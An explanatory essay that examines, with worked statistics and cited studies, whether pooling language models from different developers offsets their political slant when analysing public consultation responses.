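# Whether pooling language models from different developers cancels political slant in the processing of public input

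## What is pooled, and what it would mean for slant to cancel

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a plan and invites anyone to comment in writing before it makes a decision. Large consultations draw hundreds of thousands of comments, and officials have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do part of the reading. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that found political bias in these models. One proposed remedy is to put the same comments through models from several developers and combine the results, so that one model's slant offsets another's.

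### The task: Consult

The UK government's tool for this work is Consult. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), builds it for other departments. The argument for Consult is that it saves labour. *Consult (GOV.UK)*, a directory entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, reports that a consultation with 30,000 responses takes about 25 analysts three months. It also reports that the government runs 700 to 800 consultations a year at a total cost of around £80 million. DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives about 500 consultations and £20 million, so the possible saving is rather uncertain.

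Consult finds themes in the responses, then labels each response with the themes it touches. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from May 2025, describes both steps. To find themes, the model sorts the responses by whether they agree or disagree with the proposal, reads them in batches grouped by position, and lists the themes in each batch. It merges the lists, removes duplicates and rewords any theme that takes a side. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the final list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The model then goes through the responses one by one, assigns to each as many of these themes as apply (sometimes none), and gives a reason for its choice.

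In the version the record describes, a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did all of this. Officials can change any of its outputs, and they write the consultation report themselves. Other projects bring AI closer to writing the final text. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot, backed by the UK's housing ministry, exploring how AI can help planning officers review, group and summarise what residents and developers say about local plans. The whole task that a public body might one day hand over to AI is therefore to find themes, assign comments to them and write a summary.

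Developers of such tools usually test them by comparing their output with human readings. DSIT had a senior policy adviser judge whether responses were for or against a proposal, and the tool agreed with the adviser about 85 per cent of the time, about as often as other human labellers did. In a later test, reported in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, and the tool's theme labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other.

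Good agreement of this sort does not show whether a model's errors favour one side. Suppose that 100 people comment, 60 for a proposal and 40 against, and the model misreads 15 of them, giving an accuracy of 85 per cent. If it errs about equally in both directions, the totals barely change. If all 15 are objections that it records as support, the department sees a split of 75 to 25.

### Lean, slant and the benchmark

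*Citizen input* is the free text that members of the public write in consultations or online deliberations. A model's *lean* is its tendency to favour one political side across many questions or tasks. *Slant* is how far, and in which direction, an output differs from a stated benchmark. A *pool*, or ensemble, is a set of models given the same task, together with a rule for combining their outputs by averaging numbers, voting on labels or merging texts.

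A model can have a political lean without slanting the public input it processes. For example, a model that sides with tenants whenever a researcher asks it about housing policy may still summarise landlords' comments faithfully. Finding out whether it does requires measuring its summaries against a benchmark.

A neutral benchmark is hard to find for policy questions, such as whether the government should cap rents. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. Taking no position isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger. A researcher can still choose a reference, such as the average answer in a national survey, but someone with different politics can reject that choice, which shifts the argument from the model to where the centre is.

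A summary of citizen input is easier to judge, because it can be compared with the input. Suppose a model summarises the 60 comments for a rent cap and the 40 against in ten lines, and gives the objections one line. The objections made up 40 per cent of the input but got 10 per cent of the space, so the summary, measured by space, has a slant of 30 percentage points towards the proposal. Supporters and opponents of the cap would get the same figure, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether rent caps are a good idea.

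They might still disagree about the standard. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, stress that summarising involves selection, since similar views get grouped together, and that at the limit it becomes a procedure for turning many inputs into one decision. If all 40 objectors sent in the same paragraph, one line may be enough to report the argument, but the reader should also be told that 40 people made it. Counting lines also misses slanted wording, since a summary could give the objections their four lines and still call the objectors a vocal minority. Proportional space is therefore one of several defensible benchmarks, and an evaluator has to state the benchmark before measuring anything. The advantage over policy questions is that anyone who has the comments can check the result.

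The benchmark is also limited to the comments received. The Department for Transport cautions in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) that respondents generally select themselves, so the share of comments that mention a theme is a poor guide to the share of the public that holds the view. Even if the country is evenly split on rent caps, a faithful summary of the 100 comments still reports 60 to 40. A model that adjusted the figure towards national opinion would be adding slant, even if there were good reasons for the adjustment.

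### The case for pooling

Members of the public have also raised concerns about political bias. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 discussion sessions about Consult that the research foundation held with 144 UK adults in May and June 2025. Most participants (60 per cent) ended up positive about the tool. Participants were most concerned about manipulation of the model and its environmental impact, but many groups were also uneasy about using a model from a US company, partly because they worried about political bias. One participant wanted assurance that the model was "not either right or left leaning". Nesta recommended that i.AI look at alternatives to GPT-4o. i.AI replied that it can change the model in any of its tools and was already testing others, although OpenAI's had performed best.

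Changing the supplier replaces one company's tendencies with another's. Pooling aims to cancel those tendencies, and there is a serious argument for it. A model's politics come at least partly from choices about which text to train on, how to reward its answers and what it should decline to say. Each company makes those choices with its own staff, data and internal policy, and under the laws and norms of its own country, so the models are unlikely to all err in the same direction and by the same amount. Where their errors differ, a combination should be closer to the benchmark than a single model chosen without knowing its slant. The public body also doesn't need to determine which company is biased or retrain any model.

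There is evidence that models differ politically. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures, then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its own description was. The main axis of disagreement, accounting for 54.7 per cent of the variation, ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end, and Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, were at the other. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. The models date from 2024 and now have successors, but a supporter of pooling would hope for differences like these.

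This is not enough to show that pooling cancels slant, though. Buyl and colleagues compare models with one another and expressly decline to judge which are neutral. Two models at opposite ends of the resulting scale could both be to the left, or both to the right, of an outside benchmark.

The most developed version of the idea, "neutrality through diversity" by Fisher and colleagues, has the same gap. It concerns the whole range of AI systems in use, not a single pooled output, and its formal condition is that the variance of the systems' responses to a given input exceeds some threshold. In the rent consultation, three models could meet that condition by giving the objections 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the space in their summaries, where the input would warrant 40. The average would be 20 per cent, and all three summaries would underrepresent the same people. For slant to cancel in a pool,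 there must be models on each side of the benchmark.

### What a pool can vary

"Different models" can mean several things, and the case for pooling is stronger for some of them than for others.

A pool that varies the developer might combine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies train and correct their models separately, but all three are American and could well draw on much of the same public text. A pool that varies the country might add a French and a Chinese model, in the hope that different laws, languages and political norms shape those models differently. How much nationality matters is in dispute. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024), which compared models from the United States, Europe, and China and the Middle East, found no statistically significant association between a model's region and its ideological orientation.

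A pool that varies the *training lineage* combines models with separate lineages. A model's lineage includes the base model its developer started from, the data the developer used, and any older "teacher" model whose outputs it was trained on. Company names and countries are a poor guide to lineage, because three firms in three countries can each adapt the same freely available base model. A pool of their products would look diverse but share that base model.

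The Department for Transport uses a tool that pools several models, but in version 1.0 all of them belong to Google's Gemini family. The tool makes several passes over the responses, shuffling their order each time, and labels a comment with a theme only when a majority of the models agree. The department gives bias mitigation as one reason for this design. Repetition and shuffling can even out errors that vary from run to run, but a bias the whole family shares will appear in every pass. The department checked for bias and found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, though this is different from political slant.

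### Three meanings of "cancel"

Suppose a department assembles a varied pool of models and averages their results. People who say the slants will cancel may mean any of three outcomes.

- **Zero on average.** Over many issues, the pool's slants to the left and to the right add up to nothing. The pool has no lean.
- **Zero on each issue.** The pool's output matches the benchmark in every single consultation.
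- **Smaller than the best member.** Some slant remains, but its typical size, regardless of direction, is below that of every model in the pool.

Invented figures for two consultations, one on rent caps and one on longer prison sentences, show how far these can differ. The figures are in percentage points. A plus sign means too much space for the side the left usually takes, and a minus sign means too much for the side the right usually takes.

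| | Rents | Sentencing | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +30 | −10 | +10 | 20 |
| Model B | +10 | −30 | −10 | 20 |
| Model C | −10 | +30 | +10 | 20 |
| Pool of A and B | +20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Pool of A and C | +10 | +10 | +10 | 10 |

The pool of A and B has no lean on average across the two issues, but it misstates each consultation by 20 points, and its typical error is no smaller than that of A or B alone. A researcher who reported only the average would call it balanced. The pool of A and C leans left exactly as much as its members do, but its summaries are twice as close to what people wrote.

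The outcome that matters depends on the reader. A researcher comparing models in general will look at the average. A minister deciding on rents reads one summary of one consultation, and if it is slanted against the landlords who objected, an opposite slant in a summary about prisons does not help them. Fisher and colleagues make the related point that a single model can be neutral in expectation and still biased in a specific instance. Processing citizen input calls for zero slant on each issue, which is the most demanding outcome.

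The practical test is to compare the pool with its best member, because a department could buy one good model instead of several if it knew which one was good. In the table, A is the better choice on sentencing and C on rents, and their pool does as well as the better model on both issues without anyone having to choose. The pool of A and B does worse on each issue than the better of the two, because both models err on the same side.

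## What averaging and voting do to a shared slant

Pooling models A and B in the rent example didn't cancel their slant because both gave too much space to the same side. Any equally weighted average keeps whatever slant its members share, while a majority vote can shrink or enlarge it.

### Common slant and individual slant

Take one consultation and three models with slants of +30, +20 and +10 percentage points. Their average is +20, and each model's slant is the sum of two parts:

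> slant of a model = common slant + individual slant

The common slant is the pool's average, here +20. The individual slants are the models' differences from that average, which are +10, 0 and −10. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so when a department averages the three outputs, the individual slants cancel and the common slant of +20 remains.

Adding more models from the same market does little to reduce a slant they share. Suppose the models' slants average +20, where zero is neutral, and a single model typically differs from that average by 10 points. The mean slant of four models picked at random will typically be about 5 points from +20, and that of 25 models about 2 points, because the distance shrinks with the square root of the number of models. A larger pool is more predictable, but its slant settles at +20 rather than at zero.

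The common slant depends on which models are in the pool, however, so adding a model can change it. If the department adds a model with a slant of −40 to the first three, the average falls to +5. Supporters of pooling hope for this result, and it is possible if the new model is far enough on the other side of the benchmark to offset the rest.

### The average compared with its members

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby worked out in the 1990s how the error of an average relates to the errors of its members. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate their result, the ambiguity decomposition:

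> squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread among the members

The spread is the mean squared distance of the members' slants from their average. Squaring treats left and right slants alike and gives large slants extra weight. Here are five models, with slants written as fractions, so 0.40 means +40 percentage points.

| Model | Slant | Slant squared | Distance from average | Distance squared |
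|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.00 | 0.0250 |

The pool's slant is 0.25, so its squared error is 0.0625, which equals the members' average squared error (0.0875) minus their spread (0.0250). Since the spread can't be negative, the pool's squared error is never larger than its members' average. This guarantee is of some use to a department that would otherwise pick a supplier blindly.

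It is also a low standard. The pool is more accurate than models 1, 2 and 3, as accurate as model 4, and less accurate than model 5, whose squared error is 25 times smaller. Including model 5 did reduce the pool's slant, since the other four alone would average 0.325. But model 5 would need a slant of −1.30 (130 percentage points) to bring the pool to zero, which is impossible because a summary cannot misstate a share of space by more than 100 percentage points.

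The spread doesn't depend on the right answer, so an official could calculate the 0.0250 from the five outputs without reading any comments. It measures how much the pool improves on its typical member, but not how close the pool is to what people wrote. If every slant in the table were 0.25 lower, the models would disagree just as much, but their average would be exactly right. Disagreement among models is therefore no evidence that their slants have cancelled.

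Disagreement among models is not worth seeking for its own sake. Five identical models, each with a slant of 0.25, would have no spread and would produce the same pooled result as the five in the table. The spread in the table only offsets the larger errors of the individual models. For this reason, Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximising diversity.

They also prove that a pool's bias equals the average bias of its members if they belong to one family and differ only through chance in their training, but is always lower than that average if they belong to sufficiently different families. Mixed pools therefore have an advantage over a single-family pool like the Department for Transport's, but the comparison is again with the average member. In the table, this advantage is the drop from 0.0875 to 0.0625, which still leaves a slant of 25 points.

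### Why extra models soon stop helping

So far each model has had one fixed slant. In practice a model's slant changes from one consultation to the next, and a department that runs many consultations will want to know the pool's typical error across all of them. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, set out the formula for this, which they credit to Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano:

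> error = bias² + variance/n + (1 − 1/n) × covariance

Here n is the number of models, and the error is the pool's squared slant, averaged over consultations. Bias is the pool's lean, meaning the slant averaged over all models and consultations. Variance is how much a typical model's slant varies around its own average. Covariance is how much two models' slants vary together, and it is positive if they tend to go further left than usual in the same consultations. Machine-learning researchers normally apply the formula to variation from training data, but the algebra is the same for variation between consultations.

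Suppose the bias is 20 percentage points, each model's slant has a variance of 100 (so it typically moves 10 points either way), and the covariance between any two models is 30.

| Models | Bias² | Variance/n | Covariance term | Error | Typical slant (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 24 | 444 | 21.1 |
| 25 | 400 | 4 | 28.8 | 432.8 | 20.8 |
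| No limit | 400 | 0 | 30 | 430 | 20.7 |

Going from one model to five reduces the typical slant by a little over one point, and adding any number of further models would reduce it by less than half a point more. Without the bias, the same five models would cut the typical slant from 10 points to 6.6, so pooling works quite well on the part of the error it can reduce.

Brown and colleagues point out that an equivalent formula appeared in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. An investor who buys shares in many companies loses little if any one of them fails, but still loses money when the whole market falls.

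### Correlation is a different problem from common slant

The formula has separate terms for bias and covariance, which people who discuss pooling often confuse. Models can have strongly correlated errors without sharing a lean, and vice versa.

Suppose one model scores +3 and +1 on two issues, and another scores −1 and −3. Their slants correlate perfectly, since both are two points further left on the first issue than on the second. Their average slants are opposite, +2 and −2, so the pool has no lean overall. Yet it is still off by +1 on the first issue and −1 on the second. (With only two issues, any correlation comes out at +1 or −1. But the example works just as well with a hundred issues, as long as the second model is always four points to the right of the first.)

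If the second model instead scores +1 and +3, the two models' slants have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible. Their average is +2 on both issues, so averaging removes all the variation between issues but doesn't reduce the lean.

Two models' errors can therefore have a low correlation even if their slants don't offset each other. A pool of models with opposite average leans can still be inaccurate on a particular issue, such as rent caps.

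The most common measure of how much a pool gains from its size deals only with correlation. It is the effective number of models, from a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two models. The formula converts n correlated models into an effective size, the number of independent models whose average would vary by the same amount. If r is zero, nine models count as nine. If r is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and adding more models cannot raise the figure above 1/r, which is 2. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied the formula to teams of language models and found an effective size of about 1.2 for thirty copies of one model that debated multiple-choice questions.

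The effective number of models accounts for the variance and covariance terms in the previous formula but leaves out the bias term, which is 400 in the table above. In that table, r is 30/100, or 0.3, so five models count as about 2.3. Dividing the variance of 100 by the effective number before rounding gives 44, the sum of the variance and covariance terms in the row for five models. Nine fully independent models, each with a lean of +20, have an effective number of nine but still have a pooled lean of +20.

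How a study estimates r also matters. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate one version of it from how often two agents give the same answer. This estimate rises just as much when two models both read a comment correctly as when both misread it in the same way.

### Majority votes

Averaging suits numbers, such as the share of a summary devoted to objections. For labels, such as "supports the proposal" or "opposes it", voting is more common, and the Department for Transport's tool uses it.

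The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as a theorem about majority votes between two options by competent, independent voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the standard modern statement, in which an odd number of voters each pick the correct option independently and with the same probability, which is greater than a half. The majority then becomes more likely to be correct with every pair of voters added, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

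Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that one option is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. Labelling a comment as for or against a proposal usually meets the assumption, because the person who wrote it held one of those positions. Whether the government should cap rents may have no correct answer, so the theorem doesn't support settling that question by a vote among models.

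The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being wrong rises toward certainty as the group grows. The same mathematics applies to a comment so ambiguous that human readers would split evenly over whether it takes the left's side or the right's. If nine independent models each read it as left-wing with probability 0.6, the majority does so with probability 0.73. With 25 models, the probability is 0.85. Out of 1,000 such comments, a fair reading would put 500 on the left, a single model about 600, and the vote of nine about 733. The vote more than doubles the slant, from 10 percentage points to 23.

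Averaging would have left the slant at 10. If the department records each comment as the fraction of models that read it as left-wing, so that six out of nine counts as 0.67, the total is again about 600. Voting enlarges the slant because it counts a comment that five of the nine models read as left-wing the same as one that all nine do.

However, there is a good case for voting when comments are clear. Suppose nine models share a slant that makes each misread an objection as support 30 per cent of the time, and none makes the opposite mistake. Given 40 objections, one model would misread 12 on average. A majority vote of the nine would misread about 4 if their errors were independent, while averaging their readings would leave the error at 12. Voting is therefore better than averaging at reducing a shared slant when each model is still more likely to read a comment correctly than incorrectly.

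Most consultations will contain both kinds of comment. Suppose that 80 out of 100 are clear and each model labels them correctly 99 per cent of the time. The other 20 are objections in polite or roundabout language, and each model recognises them only 40 per cent of the time. One model gets about 87 of the 100 right, and a vote of nine gets about 85. The vote corrects occasional errors on clear comments but records about 15 of the 20 objections as support, compared with 12 for a single model. The slant grows, although overall accuracy hardly changes. As Wood and colleagues prove, a majority vote can do worse than its typical member, which cannot happen with an average judged by squared error.

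### Votes that are not independent

These calculations all assume independent models. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" among human voters, and they replace the theorem with a more modest one, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. Krishna Ladha had earlier shown that even when votes are correlated, a majority does better than its typical member if voters are competent and the average correlation is low enough.

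How low depends on the source of the correlation. Karge describes a much-studied model with an "opinion leader" who doesn't vote. Each voter copies the leader's choice with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. For language models, the leader could stand for anything that pushes them all the same way on a given comment, such as a stock phrase that appears in their training text mostly on one side of an argument.

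Karge shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability that a voter copies the leader. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time on their own, a large group can outvote a wrong leader only if each voter copies with a probability below one in six, which corresponds to a correlation of just 0.03. Above that level the group errs whenever the leader does, so even a thousand voters are right only 60 per cent of the time. Voters who are right 80 per cent of the time can outvote a wrong leader up to a correlation of about 0.14. Labels are therefore fairly robust for clear comments but very sensitive to anything the models share on close calls.

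When a shared slant makes the wrong reading of a comment the more likely one, a vote among more independent models is more slanted. If the nine models that tip an ambiguous comment leftward with probability 0.6 were perfectly correlated, they would act as one model, and the vote would also go left with probability 0.6. Their independence raises that probability to 0.73.

A department can't detect a shared slant by looking at the votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel whose members are all wrong looks the same to its user as one whose members are all right. Nor is disagreement a reliable sign that the majority is wrong. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61 per cent of cases.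 Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing the number of splits with what independent voters would produce. Fewer splits than expected, after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, is evidence that the members depend on one another, but it would not show which way they lean.

Language models do share errors of this kind. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which most agents gave the same wrong answer and a minority gave the right one, so a majority vote always fails. Its alternative has another model compare the agents' reasoning at the point where it diverges, and this recovered the right answer in 65 per cent of these cases on a set of school mathematics problems. But the researchers could train the comparing model on problems with known answers, which are harder to find for ambiguous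 comments.

### The precedent of election polls

Election forecasters have pooled imperfect sources for years, and can measure the pool's error once the votes are counted. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared polls with election results to measure how much error the polls of a single race share. They used 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

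Across all the races, the errors centred on roughly zero, so the polls favoured neither party overall, but polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction. The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates the error common to a race's polls from the scatter among them. The common error, regardless of direction, averaged 2.1 percentage points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. As a check, they ran the model on simulated polls with no common error, and the resulting estimate was only about 0.2 points.

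The errors in these polls canceled in the weakest sense, averaging zero across races, but they did not cancel within a single race, which is what matters to someone following it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues stress that the common error "persists unchanged" however many polls one averages. Suppose that all polls of a Senate race share an error of 2.1 points and that each also has an error of its own, typically 3 points. One poll will be off by about 3.7 points, the average of ten by 2.3 and the average of a hundred by 2.1.

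The pollsters were separate companies competing to be right, but they still shared errors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters tend to miss the same hard-to-reach people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and make similar corrections for those who don't respond. Some respondents may also misreport their intentions to every pollster. Separate companies can make the same errors if they use the same methods, and this could also be true of AI developers.

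The errors were also correlated between races in the same state, at 0.39 to 0.50, so if the polls for senator overstated one party, those for governor or president tended to do so as well. On the day before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85 per cent chance of winning. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but because the errors ran in the same direction in many states, he won nearly all the key swing states and the election.

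The problem shows no sign of going away in more recent polls. Researchers who extended the method to 6,375 polls of Senate races from 1990 to 2022 report a trend towards "smaller but more uniform errors" in a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the 2018 results. Smaller errors make individual polls more accurate, but to the extent that the errors are also more uniform, averaging can remove less of them.

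The comparison with polls is generous to language models in one respect, because pollsters can measure their error after every election. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues think it unsurprising that polls favour neither party in the long run, since pollsters have strong reasons to notice and correct such a bias. A consultation has no later result to check against, so a developer learns of a slant only if someone reads the comments and compares them with the output.

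Polls that all overstate a candidate's support can still track its rise or fall if the error stays constant, because subtracting an earlier poll from a later one removes the error. Similarly, a pool of models could show whether objections to a plan grew between two rounds of a consultation even if it understated them, as long as it did so by the same amount both times.

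## How similarly models from different developers lean

Averaging models' outputs can offset a slant only if some of the models err in the opposite direction. Researchers and journalists have looked for such models mainly by asking for opinions or short pieces of writing on political issues. In most of these tests, almost every model leans left, regardless of who developed it. But which models lean furthest varies from test to test, and the shared lean weakens when models have to decide real referendums or court cases.

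### The *Washington Post* test

In mid-2026 the *Washington Post* asked the models behind six chatbots political questions designed by researchers, and requested each answer in 30 words. A reporter scored each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The table combines the scores from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* with the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figures are percentages of answers, and the last column is the left-only percentage minus the right-only percentage.

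| Model | Developer | Left only | Both | Right only | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80 | 17 | 3 | +77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 70 | 23 | 7 | +63 |
| Arya | Gab | 50 | 47 | 3 | +47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43 | 57 | 0 | +43 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40 | 27 | 33 | +7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7 | 93 | 0 | +7 |

No model gave more right-only answers than left-only ones, not even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. GPT-5.5's 3 per cent was a single answer, so the test had roughly 30 questions and each answer moves a score by about 3 points. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but the gap between +77 and +7 amounts to about 20 answers.

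If a department pools GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Grok with equal weights, their average net score is about +34, nearly five times the score of Gemini or Grok alone. Their slants don't cancel because all four lean the same way. Adding a fifth model that gave right-only answers to every question would lower the average only to about +7, the same as Gemini's score alone.

This simple average doesn't show how each model reached its score. Gemini and Grok have the same score for different reasons. Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers, while Grok took one side in 73 per cent, and its left-only and right-only answers nearly balanced only over the whole test. On trans rights, for example, The Decoder reports that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position, in line with the public stance of Elon Musk, whose company offers it.

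Grok's right-leaning answers bring a pool closer to balance on questions where GPT-5.5 and Claude argue for the left, but tilt it to the right on questions where the other models present both sides.

If a department merged the four answers into one text and kept every argument, the result would contain both sides at least 93 per cent of the time, because Gemini's answers included both that often. The left's arguments could still make up most of the text, and the *Post*'s scoring wouldn't show this, because it puts every answer that includes both positions in the same category.

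The benchmark is also open to dispute. The Decoder argues that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus. Public opinion could be used as the benchmark instead. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. By that standard, even an evenly balanced answer on the death penalty would be slightly left.

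In replies quoted by Mediaite, Google said it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. Claude could meet that standard when users ask it to argue for either side, yet still volunteer left-leaning arguments more often when answering in 30 words with no instruction to be balanced. The other developers did not respond to the newspaper.

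### Six models in a Swedish election

Thirty words leave little room to present both sides of an issue. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models longer, more ordinary writing tasks in the weeks before Sweden's election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions, such as a tax on aviation, from online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, one asking for text in favour and one asking for text against, which made 148,302 prompts across the six models.

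The neutral versions show what a model writes by default. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text from +2 (exclusively in favour of the proposition) to −2 (exclusively against it). A model's position on a proposition is the average rating of its texts over the 77 tasks. Bruinsma and colleagues compared each pair of models across all 107 propositions. The correlation is high if two models are most favourable to the same propositions, and the difference is the average distance between their positions. The table gives both measures for each model, averaged over its comparisons with the other five.

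| Model | Mean correlation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 0.236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 0.354 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and the French model Mistral have very similar profiles. The averages imply that these four differ from one another by only about 0.18 on a scale four points long. (The calculation removes the comparisons that involve GPT or Grok, using the study's separate figure of 0.568 for the difference between those two.)

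GPT differs from the cluster mainly in how strongly its texts lean. On 77 of the 107 propositions, most of its texts were neutral, but its ranking of the propositions was similar to that of the other models. Adding a model like this to a pool would move the average towards zero without adding the other side's arguments.

Grok leaned the opposite way from the other five models on some issues, mostly migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable than they were to banning burqas in public and to life sentences for teenagers. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.46, against their average of +0.83. But one model among six has limited influence on a pooled score. An equally weighted pool of all six would score +0.61 on the third legal gender, still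 clearly in favour.

The correlation between two models' positions averages 0.77 over all 15 pairs. By Kish's formula, six models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula should use the correlation between the models' errors. Positions can also correlate because almost any writer would find some easier to argue for, such as a gender-equal society, than others, such as nuclear weapons on Swedish soil.

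This scale measures support for a proposition, not a place between left and right. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first is a progressive demand and the second a conservative one. In the neutral versions, no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 propositions. Some of the similarity between the models may therefore come from a tendency to argue for whatever the prompt mentions.

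Bruinsma and colleagues looked for a partisan lean by comparing the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences remained statistically significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make many comparisons.

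This null result is weak evidence of neutrality. The quizzes place each party one or two points for or against every proposition and never at zero, so a model that writes perfectly balanced text is at least one point from every party. The measured distances all lie between 1.45 and 1.92, and a moderate preference for one party could easily go unnoticed among them. Two people were also to check the ratings by coding a sample of 540 responses, but they had not finished when the study came out.

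### What American readers see

In a study released in May 2025, political scientists Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them head to head and made 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

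Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. The slant they perceived in OpenAI's models was four times as large as in Google's. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Musk's xAI, which promotes its models as unbiased, had the second-largest perceived left-leaning slant.

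The agreement between Democrats and Republicans counters the suspicion that only conservatives see a slant. But Hall acknowledges that perception is an imperfect standard, since an accurate answer can strike readers as partisan. Slant is clearest in answers that leave something out. For example, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance, and mentioned neither the victims' families nor deterrence. Readers perceived the answer as left-leaning.

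### Four methods and their zero points

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tested 20 chat models in four ways. He counted how often they used phrases typical of Democratic or Republican members of Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". He had another model, GPT-4o-mini, classify the 20 models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how warmly they wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. He also gave each of the 20 models three political orientation tests, ten times each.

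All 20 models were closer to the Democrats in their phrasing, and their policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning. They also tended to write more warmly about figures on the left, and on average they scored left of centre in the orientation tests. Because the four methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one result would be.

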